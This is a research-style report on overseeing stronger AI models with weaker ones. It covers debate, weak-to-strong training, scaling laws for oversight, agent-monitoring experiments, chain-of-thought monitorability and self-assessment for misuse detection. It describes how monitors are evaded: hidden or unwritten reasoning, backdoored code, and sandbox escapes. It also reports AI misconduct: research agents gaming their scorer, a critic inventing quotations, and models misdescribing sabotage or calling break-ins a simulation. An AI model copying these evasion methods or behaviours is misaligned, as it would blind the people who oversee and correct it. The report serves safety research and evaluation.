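Kenton and colleagues used a simple form of debate in training. One copy of the model solved the problem and another criticised the solution, earning reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy no longer collapsed. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. That gain is modest. Preventing the collapse matters more, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid it.

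The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. A limit of 150 words worked, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, such as by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

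Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps a judge that isn't part of a training run. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a model defends its own answer without a critic. The table reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem on its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Strong model and weaker judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
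|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the argument instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. But the result suggests that a company should test whether its judge checks a critic's claims. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so longer debates may not be worthwhile when the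 company only needs a verdict.

Weak judges may also benefit from a format less adversarial than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse.

### People as the weaker judge

Another problem is that human judges tend to trust a system that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, along with a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. After questioning the chatbot, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. Participants who first read arguments for both sides did no better overall but were more accurate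 when the chatbot was wrong.

In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the AI model whose answer they were evaluating. The list didn't help. Those who received it scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

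Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using unfamiliar scientific topics and arranging for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. The judges were choosing between two statements, so their final accuracy was only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

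Results for the AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When copies of the same model deliberated, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. A company that replaces human judges with a panel of AI models can't assume that debate will help the panel as it helped people.

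### AI systems working on the problem

Since 2026, AI agents have also searched for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

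The best method carried over fairly well to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives its PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it poorly, and they did not test the other methods at that scale.

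The 0.97 is probably also too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some of these agents, which were studying how to supervise a stronger model, exploited the weak scoring system. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

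In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test with larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training to correct faults such as deception in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

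This is the most practical success so far, but Sonnet 5 had help that a weak supervisor would often lack. Benchmarks showed whether each attempt had worked, so it didn't have to judge Opus 4.8's behaviour unaided. Anthropic had also learned from the earlier cheating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) explains that, in the wider project, a monitor approved the agents' code before it ran and a separate evaluator withheld some test data from them. Another check of about 1,600 transcripts still found attempted cheating in 39.

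Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to produce convincing research with systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. People could then check the work extensively and still approve an unsafe model.

### Training a model and catching a rare act

Even complete success at weak-to-strong training would not show that a weak model can catch a strong one's rare harmful acts. PGR measures average accuracy, and many of the tests contain similar numbers of positive and negative examples. If only one transcript in 10,000 contained sabotage, a model that labeled every transcript harmless would be 99.99% accurate but miss every case of sabotage.

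Training can also tolerate mistakes that monitoring can't. A student learns from thousands of labels, and random errors among them tend to cancel out. A monitor gets only one or a few chances to catch an agent deleting the backups. A strong model might also behave well whenever it expects to be graded, which would leave the supervisor with nothing to correct in training. The student in Burns and colleagues' experiment, however, had no aims of its own and was not trying to evade its supervisor's checks.

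In its August work, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Its automated researchers improved scores by testing one method after another, and they couldn't do that for a failure that no test measures.

The difference remains even when weak overseers watch a strong agent in use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine the scores of several weak overseers into a penalty for departing from a safe default action. The weight on that penalty, λ, changes after every step:

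new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss measures the harm done on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. After a harmful step the system becomes more cautious, and after a harmless one it relaxes slightly. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the chosen rate.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average rate of harmful actions. With α set at 1%, an agent could still take about 100 harmful actions in 10,000, and a single one could do serious damage. The system also needs feedback after each step on whether harm occurred, and successful sabotage would hide that.

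A model can also be too weak to supervise another's training and still be a useful monitor. For example, it may be unable to tell whether a proof is correct but still notice that the agent writing it has copied the company's passwords to an outside server.

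## What happens to detection as the capability gap grows?

A weaker monitor usually catches less as the capability gap between it and the production model grows. How much less depends on the task, what the monitor can read, and how much reasoning the production model can do without writing it down. Researchers have measured parts of this since 2025, first in games between AI models and then with monitors that read agents' work.

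### Rating the overseer and its opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between two models. Unlike the experiments on weak-to-strong training, theirs didn't train either model. They called the overseer the Guard and the model trying to get past it the Houdini, and rated both with the Elo system from chess. Under that system, the Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

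chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is 1/11, or about 9%. That 9% follows from how Elo defines its points, so it isn't a discovery about AI.

The experiments measured how far general ability carries over into skill at a particular kind of oversight. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They assumed that skill at a game follows general ability in three straight stretches. Below some minimum, g₁, a model can't play at all and small improvements make no difference. Above it, skill rises steadily. Beyond an upper point, g₂, extra ability stops helping, as it does for two perfect players of noughts and crosses. On the rising stretch,

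skill = lowest skill + α × (g − g₁),

where g is the general rating and α is the number of points of skill each general point brings.

Suppose the game favours neither side and α is the same for both. If α is 1, a Guard that is 400 points behind in general capability would win 9% of the time. If α is 0.5, the gap in the game is only 200 points and the Guard would win 24% of the time. If α is 2, the gap is 800 points and the Guard would win 1% of the time. A general gap of 400 points is large, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two successive versions of Google's mid-priced model, were 85 points apart. A Guard that far behind would win 38% of the time if α is 1.

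The researchers first tested the three-stretch model on a counting game with a known perfect strategy. They had language models write programs to play it and found the expected pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

### Four oversight games

Each model in the main experiments received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, because catching deception and practising it are different skills. The last column below gives estimated success rates for a Houdini 400 general points above the starting Guard.

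| Game | The Guard's job | More capable Guards | More capable Houdinis | Estimated success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk, then vote to find the one hidden enemy | Much better | Better | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds of argument | Better | About the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor decides whether a program contains hidden behaviour | Slightly better | Much better | 10.0% |
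| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | Better | About the same | 9.4% |

In Debate and Wargames, the Guard's ability mattered more than the size of the gap. More capable judges got better results, but judging did not get harder when the debaters improved. This makes sense in Debate because both debaters are the same model, so a gain in persuasiveness helps the true side as well as the false one. The pattern held on three of the four question sets tested.

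The Wargames result is harder to trust. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result may reflect skill at describing an escape to a narrator rather than skill at escaping. All the Houdinis also used roughly similar strategies.

In Backdoor Code, a Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input. It won if the program worked as intended and the Guard didn't flag it. Its success rate is therefore a product:

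P(undetected success) = P(it works) × P(missed, if it works).

More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of weaker Houdinis. Suppose one model's backdoors work half the time, another's work 90% of the time, and the Guard misses 20% of the working backdoors from each. The first model then succeeds undetected in 10% of its attempts and the second in 18%.

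This distinction helps a company decide what to fix. If the first factor has risen, tighter limits on what the agent can do may help as much as a better monitor. If the second has risen, the monitor has fallen behind.

The game also leaves out false alarms. The Guards judged only programs that contained a working backdoor, so a Guard that flagged every program would have won every time. A Guard's win rate is therefore not the recall a company would get from a monitor with an acceptable false-positive rate.

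### Can a chain of monitors bridge the gap?

One proposal for handling a large capability gap is to cross it in steps. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and work out when it helps.

Let D be the total general gap, n the number of steps, and A the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If α is 1 for both sides, each step covers a gap of D/n, and every step has to succeed:

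success = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | Total gap | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 points | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| 400 points | 400 points | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| 400 points | 1,000 points | 3% | 13% | 25% |

When the Guard has only even odds against an equally capable opponent, adding steps lowers its chance of success. Each step is easier than the full leap, but the Guard is still more likely to lose it than win it, and has to win several. When the Guard has a strong advantage against an equally capable opponent, smaller steps let it use that advantage, and a chain of them can multiply its chance of success. The case for supervising AI in stages therefore depends on finding kinds of checking that give the checker this strong advantage.

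Engels and colleagues estimated success in their four games using the best number of steps for each. Even then, at a capability gap of 400 points, the success rate was between 9.4% and 13.5% in three of them. In the fourth, Debate, it was 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other three games.

The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1103, to ChatGPT-4o, rated 1377, so no game had a gap wider than 274 points. To estimate results for larger gaps, the researchers extended their fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that neither side's skill would level off. In Backdoor Code, the extended lines predict that oversight would fail 90% of the time at a 400-point gap, but even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

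The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that each approved model is safe to rely on. But a flaw that the first Guard can't recognise might pass every later check too. The researchers tested only single steps, and they prompted the Houdinis to misbehave instead of training them to. The specific percentages are therefore weak forecasts, but the result that chains help only when the checker has an advantage is more reliable because it follows from the arithmetic.

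Engels and colleagues extend the arithmetic to repeated handovers. If every new generation needs its own round of oversight, each round fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the time until the chance of still having control falls to half is

half-life = time between rounds × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p).

With a round every six months, the half-life is a little over three years if p is 10% and about 34 years if p is 1%.

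### Monitors reading agents' work

Deployed monitors read long transcripts, and their operators have to limit false alarms. METR reproduced both conditions in the experiment that gave agents a secret side task. It used models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 as both agents and monitors, and measured their ability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

When monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, more capable monitors caught a given agent more often, and more capable agents got more side tasks past a given monitor. The ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's also helped to predict the outcome. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon facing a monitor with a 30-minute horizon (a ratio of four) would on average get more side tasks past the monitor than an agent facing a monitor with the same horizon as its own.

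If that relationship held up, a company could use it to choose the cheapest monitor that is good enough for a given agent. METR (2026) similarly writes in a progress report that such evidence can inform which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply companies can implement them.

METR's main measure has the same ambiguity as Backdoor Code, because it counts runs where the agent both completed the side task and avoided being flagged. Capable agents could have an advantage partly because they complete more side tasks, and GPT-5 failed only 9% of them. METR also reports results for only the runs where the agent completed the side task, which removes this effect and most of the effect of refusals.

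A high ratio of agent to monitor capability usually means a weak monitor, so detection could fall because the agent is far ahead or because the monitor is poor. Comparing equally matched pairs at different capability levels would help separate these two explanations. METR shows its results for pairs within 10% of each other but draws no conclusion from them.

The exact rates are also uncertain. METR set each threshold using runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Even with 120 such runs, a 5% false-positive rate depends on about six of them. Some of the resulting error margins spanned around 50 percentage points. The agents seldom tried hard to hide, and METR had not trained or heavily prompted them to. More determined agents might have widened the differences.

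A 5% false-positive rate is far too high for most companies, and these results don't show whether a weak monitor would lose more recall than a strong one at a stricter threshold. METR also set a separate threshold for each pair of agent and monitor, but a company may have to set one before it knows how the next model behaves.

### Results from newer models

In May 2026, Taylor drew on 25 expert interviews to map how AI oversight might become harder. By December, AISI had test results to compare with that forecast. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

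凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for the models AISI had tested earlier.

Those percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs, so undetected escapes made up

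0.36 × 0.45 = 16%

of the total. Both figures are useful. The 45% is closer to a measure of what the model can do when it makes the attempt. The 16% reflects how often it did so under the conditions of this test, where someone had asked it to escape. Neither figure estimates how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use.

Leaving out refusals also makes models harder to compare. If a model refuses the hardest or most harmful attempts, the remaining ones may be unusually easy. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, so the version customers use could behave differently.

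The newest model in the test, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. That rate is well above those of the earlier models but below that of Mythos 5.2, so not every new release is harder to monitor. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated sequences of actions.

Like METR's main measure, AISI's rate combines escaping with avoiding detection. A rise from under 15% to 45% could mean that the monitor missed a larger share of escapes, that Mythos 5.2 escaped more often, or both.

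The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. In another pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such suspicion could bias the results either way, since a model might behave better because it expects a check, or take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

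Developers found a similar decline in their own tests. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to.

A developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a problem, and these reports support AISI's conclusion that the trend isn't confined to one company. They don't show that the risk from the models in actual use rose by the same amount, because OpenAI's evasion results come from tests that pushed Astra to evade.

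### Is the gap itself the cause?

Four explanations could account for falling detection, and they imply different results when a company changes only one part of the system.

| Explanation | New production model, same monitor | Both upgraded by the same amount | Same models, but the monitor can now read the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability gap | Detection falls | No change | No clear prediction |
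| A monitor below the minimum ability | Little change | Detection rises once the monitor passes the minimum | Little change |
| Missing information | Falls if the new model reveals less | Little change | Detection rises |
| Reasoning that the model doesn't write down | Detection falls | Detection may still fall | Little gain |

The explanations can all be true at once, and most of the experiments change more than one thing at a time.

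Engels and colleagues provide the best evidence against relying on the gap alone. Upgrading both sides equally leaves the Guard's chances unchanged only if both gain the same amount of skill in the game from general ability. In Mafia, Guards gained more, so a Guard could improve its chances while staying the same distance behind in general ability. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more. For example, if each point of general ability gives a Guard one point of skill in the game and a Houdini two, then raising two evenly matched models by 100 general points puts the Houdini 100 points ahead in the game. The Guard's chance of winning would then fall from 50% to 36%.

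A company could therefore replace its monitor on schedule, keep the gap in general capability constant, and still get worse at a task like finding sabotage in code, though it might get better at others. The general gap is a useful warning sign, but the company would need to measure detection of each kind of harm separately to know whether it is getting better or worse.

Specialised training further weakens the link between general capability and detection. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* describes training Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, to detect scheming. The resulting monitor outperformed the smaller commercial models that the researchers only prompted, and also Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. In Engels and colleagues' terms, training can raise a Guard's rating without changing its general ability.

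### A minimum ability to do the job

Some monitors fail because they can't do the basic work, whichever agent they are watching. In METR's experiment, 23% of the transcripts were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to process, and METR recorded its suspicion score for each of these as zero. DeepSeek R1 had the same problem with 8.7% of transcripts, and every other monitor had it with 4% or less.

These failures may make the weakest monitors look worse at judging behaviour than they are. METR suggests splitting long transcripts into parts, which would at least let such a monitor read everything. The problem also grows as the production model becomes more capable, for reasons that have little to do with deception. A more capable agent takes on longer tasks, and its transcripts eventually become too long for an old monitor to read.

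Other failures came from poor understanding. GPT-4 Turbo gave a suspicion score of zero to a transcript in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes. GPT-4o noticed similar behaviour in another run but decided that it could be part of the assigned task. METR found this second kind of failure, in which the monitor notices the relevant action but misjudges it, relatively common.

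The strongest monitors had passed this minimum on the easier cases. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run of the longer and more obvious side tasks. Most of the runs it missed required only one subtle action from the agent, and METR thought people would also find them hard to catch. But it sometimes too readily accepted odd extra steps that METR expected a person to question.

If there is a minimum of this kind, upgrading a very weak monitor would suddenly improve detection, and later upgrades would bring small gains. METR's data fit that pattern in places, but the experiment had too few tasks to locate the minimum. METR also found no convincing link between a task's length and how easily monitors caught the agent, possibly because most of the side tasks took a person only a few minutes.

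### What the monitor can read

The clearest way to measure how much extra information helps a monitor is to keep the agent and the monitor the same and change only what the monitor receives. METR did this with two agents. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, their average catch rate rose by 28 percentage points. When they could read Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, it rose by only six points, from 72% to 78%.

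The difference between the two agents doesn't show that reasoning text is less useful for Claude models. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. Monitors were already catching Claude fairly often from its actions, which left less room for improvement. Because some monitors couldn't process the longest transcripts, the two agents' figures also come from different sets of runs.

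METR originally reported a gain from 39% to 92% for GPT-5, but corrected the figures in January 2026 and again in July. The final gain is about half the original, which is still a large improvement for a change that doesn't require a more capable monitor.

More text can also mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's later test on the Mythos 5 incident, the same monitor flagged far more actions after researchers removed the reasoning. The capability gap stayed the same in both tests, so it can't explain either change. A monitor needs information that helps it distinguish harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, and the production model's own account sometimes makes this harder.

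How accurately a model describes its actions to its user can vary sharply between models. In a separate AISI study, researchers gave models a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why. A monitor that relied on what the model told its user would have had much more trouble with Mythos Preview, however capable the monitor was.

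AISI's 45% comes from a monitor that saw only actions, so it can't be applied to a system like OpenAI's, which reads full transcripts, including chains of thought. Giving the monitor more to read doesn't remove the problem, though. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was also significantly less monitorable than Sol with full context, for most output lengths.

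### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A monitor can read a chain of thought only if the model writes one. To estimate how much models can do without one, AISI gave them mathematics problems without letting them write out their working, and rated the problems by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it.

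Suppose a harmful plan needs the equivalent of 20 minutes' thought. A model that can do only six minutes' worth without writing it down has to write some of its thinking out, which gives a monitor a chance to read it. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth might not have to write any of it, so the uplift from reading the chain of thought (δ in the earlier formula) could be close to zero.

The comparison is rough, because planning a harmful act isn't the same as solving a mathematics problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a second group of researchers, used a wider range of tasks and reached a similar estimate of between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide partly because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same group had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach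 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Models can also leave things out of the reasoning they do write. Researchers call this ability controllability and measure it by giving models instructions about their chain of thought, such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". In early 2026, models were bad at this. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Lee, He and colleagues, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers.

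At the time, OpenAI judged that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring. Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and additional training after pretraining both reduced it. That judgment soon became outdated as newer models gained more control. In OpenAI's tests on chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

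AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure how well models can do this when instructed, and AISI has no figures for how often they do it unprompted. But OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which suggests that a direct instruction isn't always necessary.

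OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide essential reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra secretly worked on a mathematics problem that required written reasoning, a monitor instructed to look for unrelated mathematics detected it every time. Detection is harder in real use, because the monitor isn't told which topic to look for and a model might write down only the parts of a plan that seem innocent.

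### Separating the causes

The four explanations are hard to separate, partly because the same improvement can make several of them true at once. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examined how different stages of development at OpenAI affect controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, the most basic measure of a language model's quality, could also do more without a chain of thought. Some changes to the models' architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning could increase controllability, as could training on text written by other models.

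A better-trained production model tends to widen the capability gap and reveal less of its reasoning. If a company's old monitor then catches less, the company can't tell from that result how much each change contributed. Upgrading the monitor would close the gap but wouldn't recover reasoning that the production model never wrote.

Monitoring can also get harder without any capability gap. AISI notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Two copies of Astra are equally capable, but the monitoring copy still can't read reasoning that the other copy doesn't write down.

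Pachocki and colleagues can separate the effects of pretraining, architecture and later training better than AISI can by comparing finished models from different companies. But they measured two stand-ins for monitorability, which they call imperfect, rather than the share of harmful acts that a monitor caught. METR measured that share and varied both the agents and the monitors, but its strongest agent was GPT-5, which came out before the sharp rise in unwritten reasoning. AISI tested newer agents, but its published comparison is between agents and doesn't show how a stronger or weaker monitor would have done against them.

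An experiment that combined these designs could separate most of the causes. Researchers would run several generations of agents on the same tasks and have several generations of monitors read the same transcripts, once with the agents' reasoning and once without it. They would hold the false-positive rate constant and count only runs in which the harmful act succeeded. If every monitor's recall fell by about the same amount from one generation of agents to the next, the newer agents would be harder to monitor. If only the older monitors' recall fell, the capability gap would be the more likely cause.

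Until someone runs such a test at scale, a company must judge its monitors on partial evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. However, it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

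## Can monitoring be made to keep pace?

A company can now keep a monitor as new and capable as the production model at low cost by using the production model as the monitor. It can also recheck old records with a newer model, or delay a release until the checks are ready. These methods can reduce lags in age, capability and coverage. They help less with harms nobody has thought to look for, and very little with a model that hides what it is doing. Few external rules require a company to upgrade or retest its monitors when it changes the production model.

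### A model that reviews its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude check its own conversations for misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026) that after each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation, according to the Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (凤凰网, 2026).

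The check is cheap because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in the server's cache. A separate monitor can't use another model's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation from the start. Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. If a user's message and Claude's answer come to 3,000 tokens, and the instruction and assessment to 60, the check adds roughly

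60 ÷ 3,000 = 2%

to the computing for that turn. On real traffic, 凤凰网 puts the extra cost at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some systems in which a separate model rereads everything.

Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments, which Claude learned to reproduce. Anthropic trained Claude only on the assessment at the end, not on the conversation before it, so that Claude wouldn't learn from the harmful requests or change how it answered users. Second, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for a valid format, the right verdict, the right category and subcategory of harm, a correct record of whether it had refused, and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

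On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was itself a model working from written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with another model, and true recall could be higher or lower. For example, if the stronger classifier catches 80% of all harmful conversations, self-assessment would catch 78% of those, or 62% of the total, plus any it found among the 20% that the classifier missed. If it found half of those, its recall would be 72%.

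The results by model size are the best evidence that this kind of check can keep pace. Anthropic tested models of four sizes, all at a 1% false-positive rate. The smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. That is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures probably come from different sets of conversations. Comparing sizes also can't fully predict what happens from one release to the next, because a newer model may differ in other ways, such as how honestly it describes its own actions.

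Self-assessment removes the lag in age and the capability gap, because the production model is also the monitor. Its low cost makes full coverage affordable. Self-assessment may also narrow the lag in scope. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, Claude still recognised them almost as well, and recall for fraud stayed above 80%. It apparently applied its general understanding of harm to categories it hadn't been trained to detect.

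The teacher can still become outdated. Claude learns its standards from Mythos Preview's assessments, so if Mythos Preview consistently overlooks some kind of harm, Claude may learn to overlook it too. The experiments on weak-to-strong training found the same problem with systematic mistakes. A company that uses an old teacher to train a new model would bring back some of the lag that self-assessment is meant to remove.

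### Why Anthropic reviews the flags later

Self-assessment works poorly as a blocking check. In Anthropic's test, it lowered attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the previously successful attacks still worked. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers did far better, although the attacks were different. A blocked attacker also learns which wording caused the block and can try another. Blocking would also bring back the delay described earlier, because the assessment starts only after Claude finishes its answer.

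Anthropic therefore keeps the flags hidden. Every night it groups them by customer organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety staff. Grouping makes a 1% false-positive rate much more tolerable. Suppose staff look only at accounts with at least three flags in a day. An innocent user with 20 conversations has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. A user with ten harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, will almost certainly reach three.

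That calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and for some users they won't be. A security researcher who studies malware every day could trigger the same false alarm in every conversation. Anthropic's answer is an allowlist, which lets an administrator add a note to the assessment instruction, for example that the user has permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but continues to flag attacks on others. The grouping also helps a patient attacker, who can spread harmful requests over several days or accounts.

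In one review, the method found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues write that it has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method found, and that Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

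### The loss of independence

The main objection to self-assessment is that it relies on the judgment of the model under suspicion. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) points out that small moderation models reason poorly but are at least isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the main model judges that prompt while it is still in the conversation. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, with fixed limits that the model's reasoning can't override.

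Self-assessment works as well as it does partly because a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls this a lack of "metacognitive coherence". A jailbreak may defeat the model's training to refuse without changing its answer when asked directly whether the request is harmful. As models become more consistent, asking directly may add less, although the models should also refuse harmful requests more often.

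The objection is stronger when the model itself is misbehaving. Self-assessment has recorded some agents taking actions that users hadn't authorised. But in the summer's break-ins, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation, and an offline monitor running on a different model accepted this claim. A self-assessment by Mythos 5 would have had the same justification in its context and might well have repeated it. A deliberately deceptive model could also lie in its assessment. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem by not showing its classifier the agent's own prose.

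Self-assessment is therefore much better suited to catching people who misuse a model than to catching a misaligned model. It also needs new training with each new model, which prompts the company to update it, but the method doesn't require the company to publish how well the new version works.

### Reading the production model's activations

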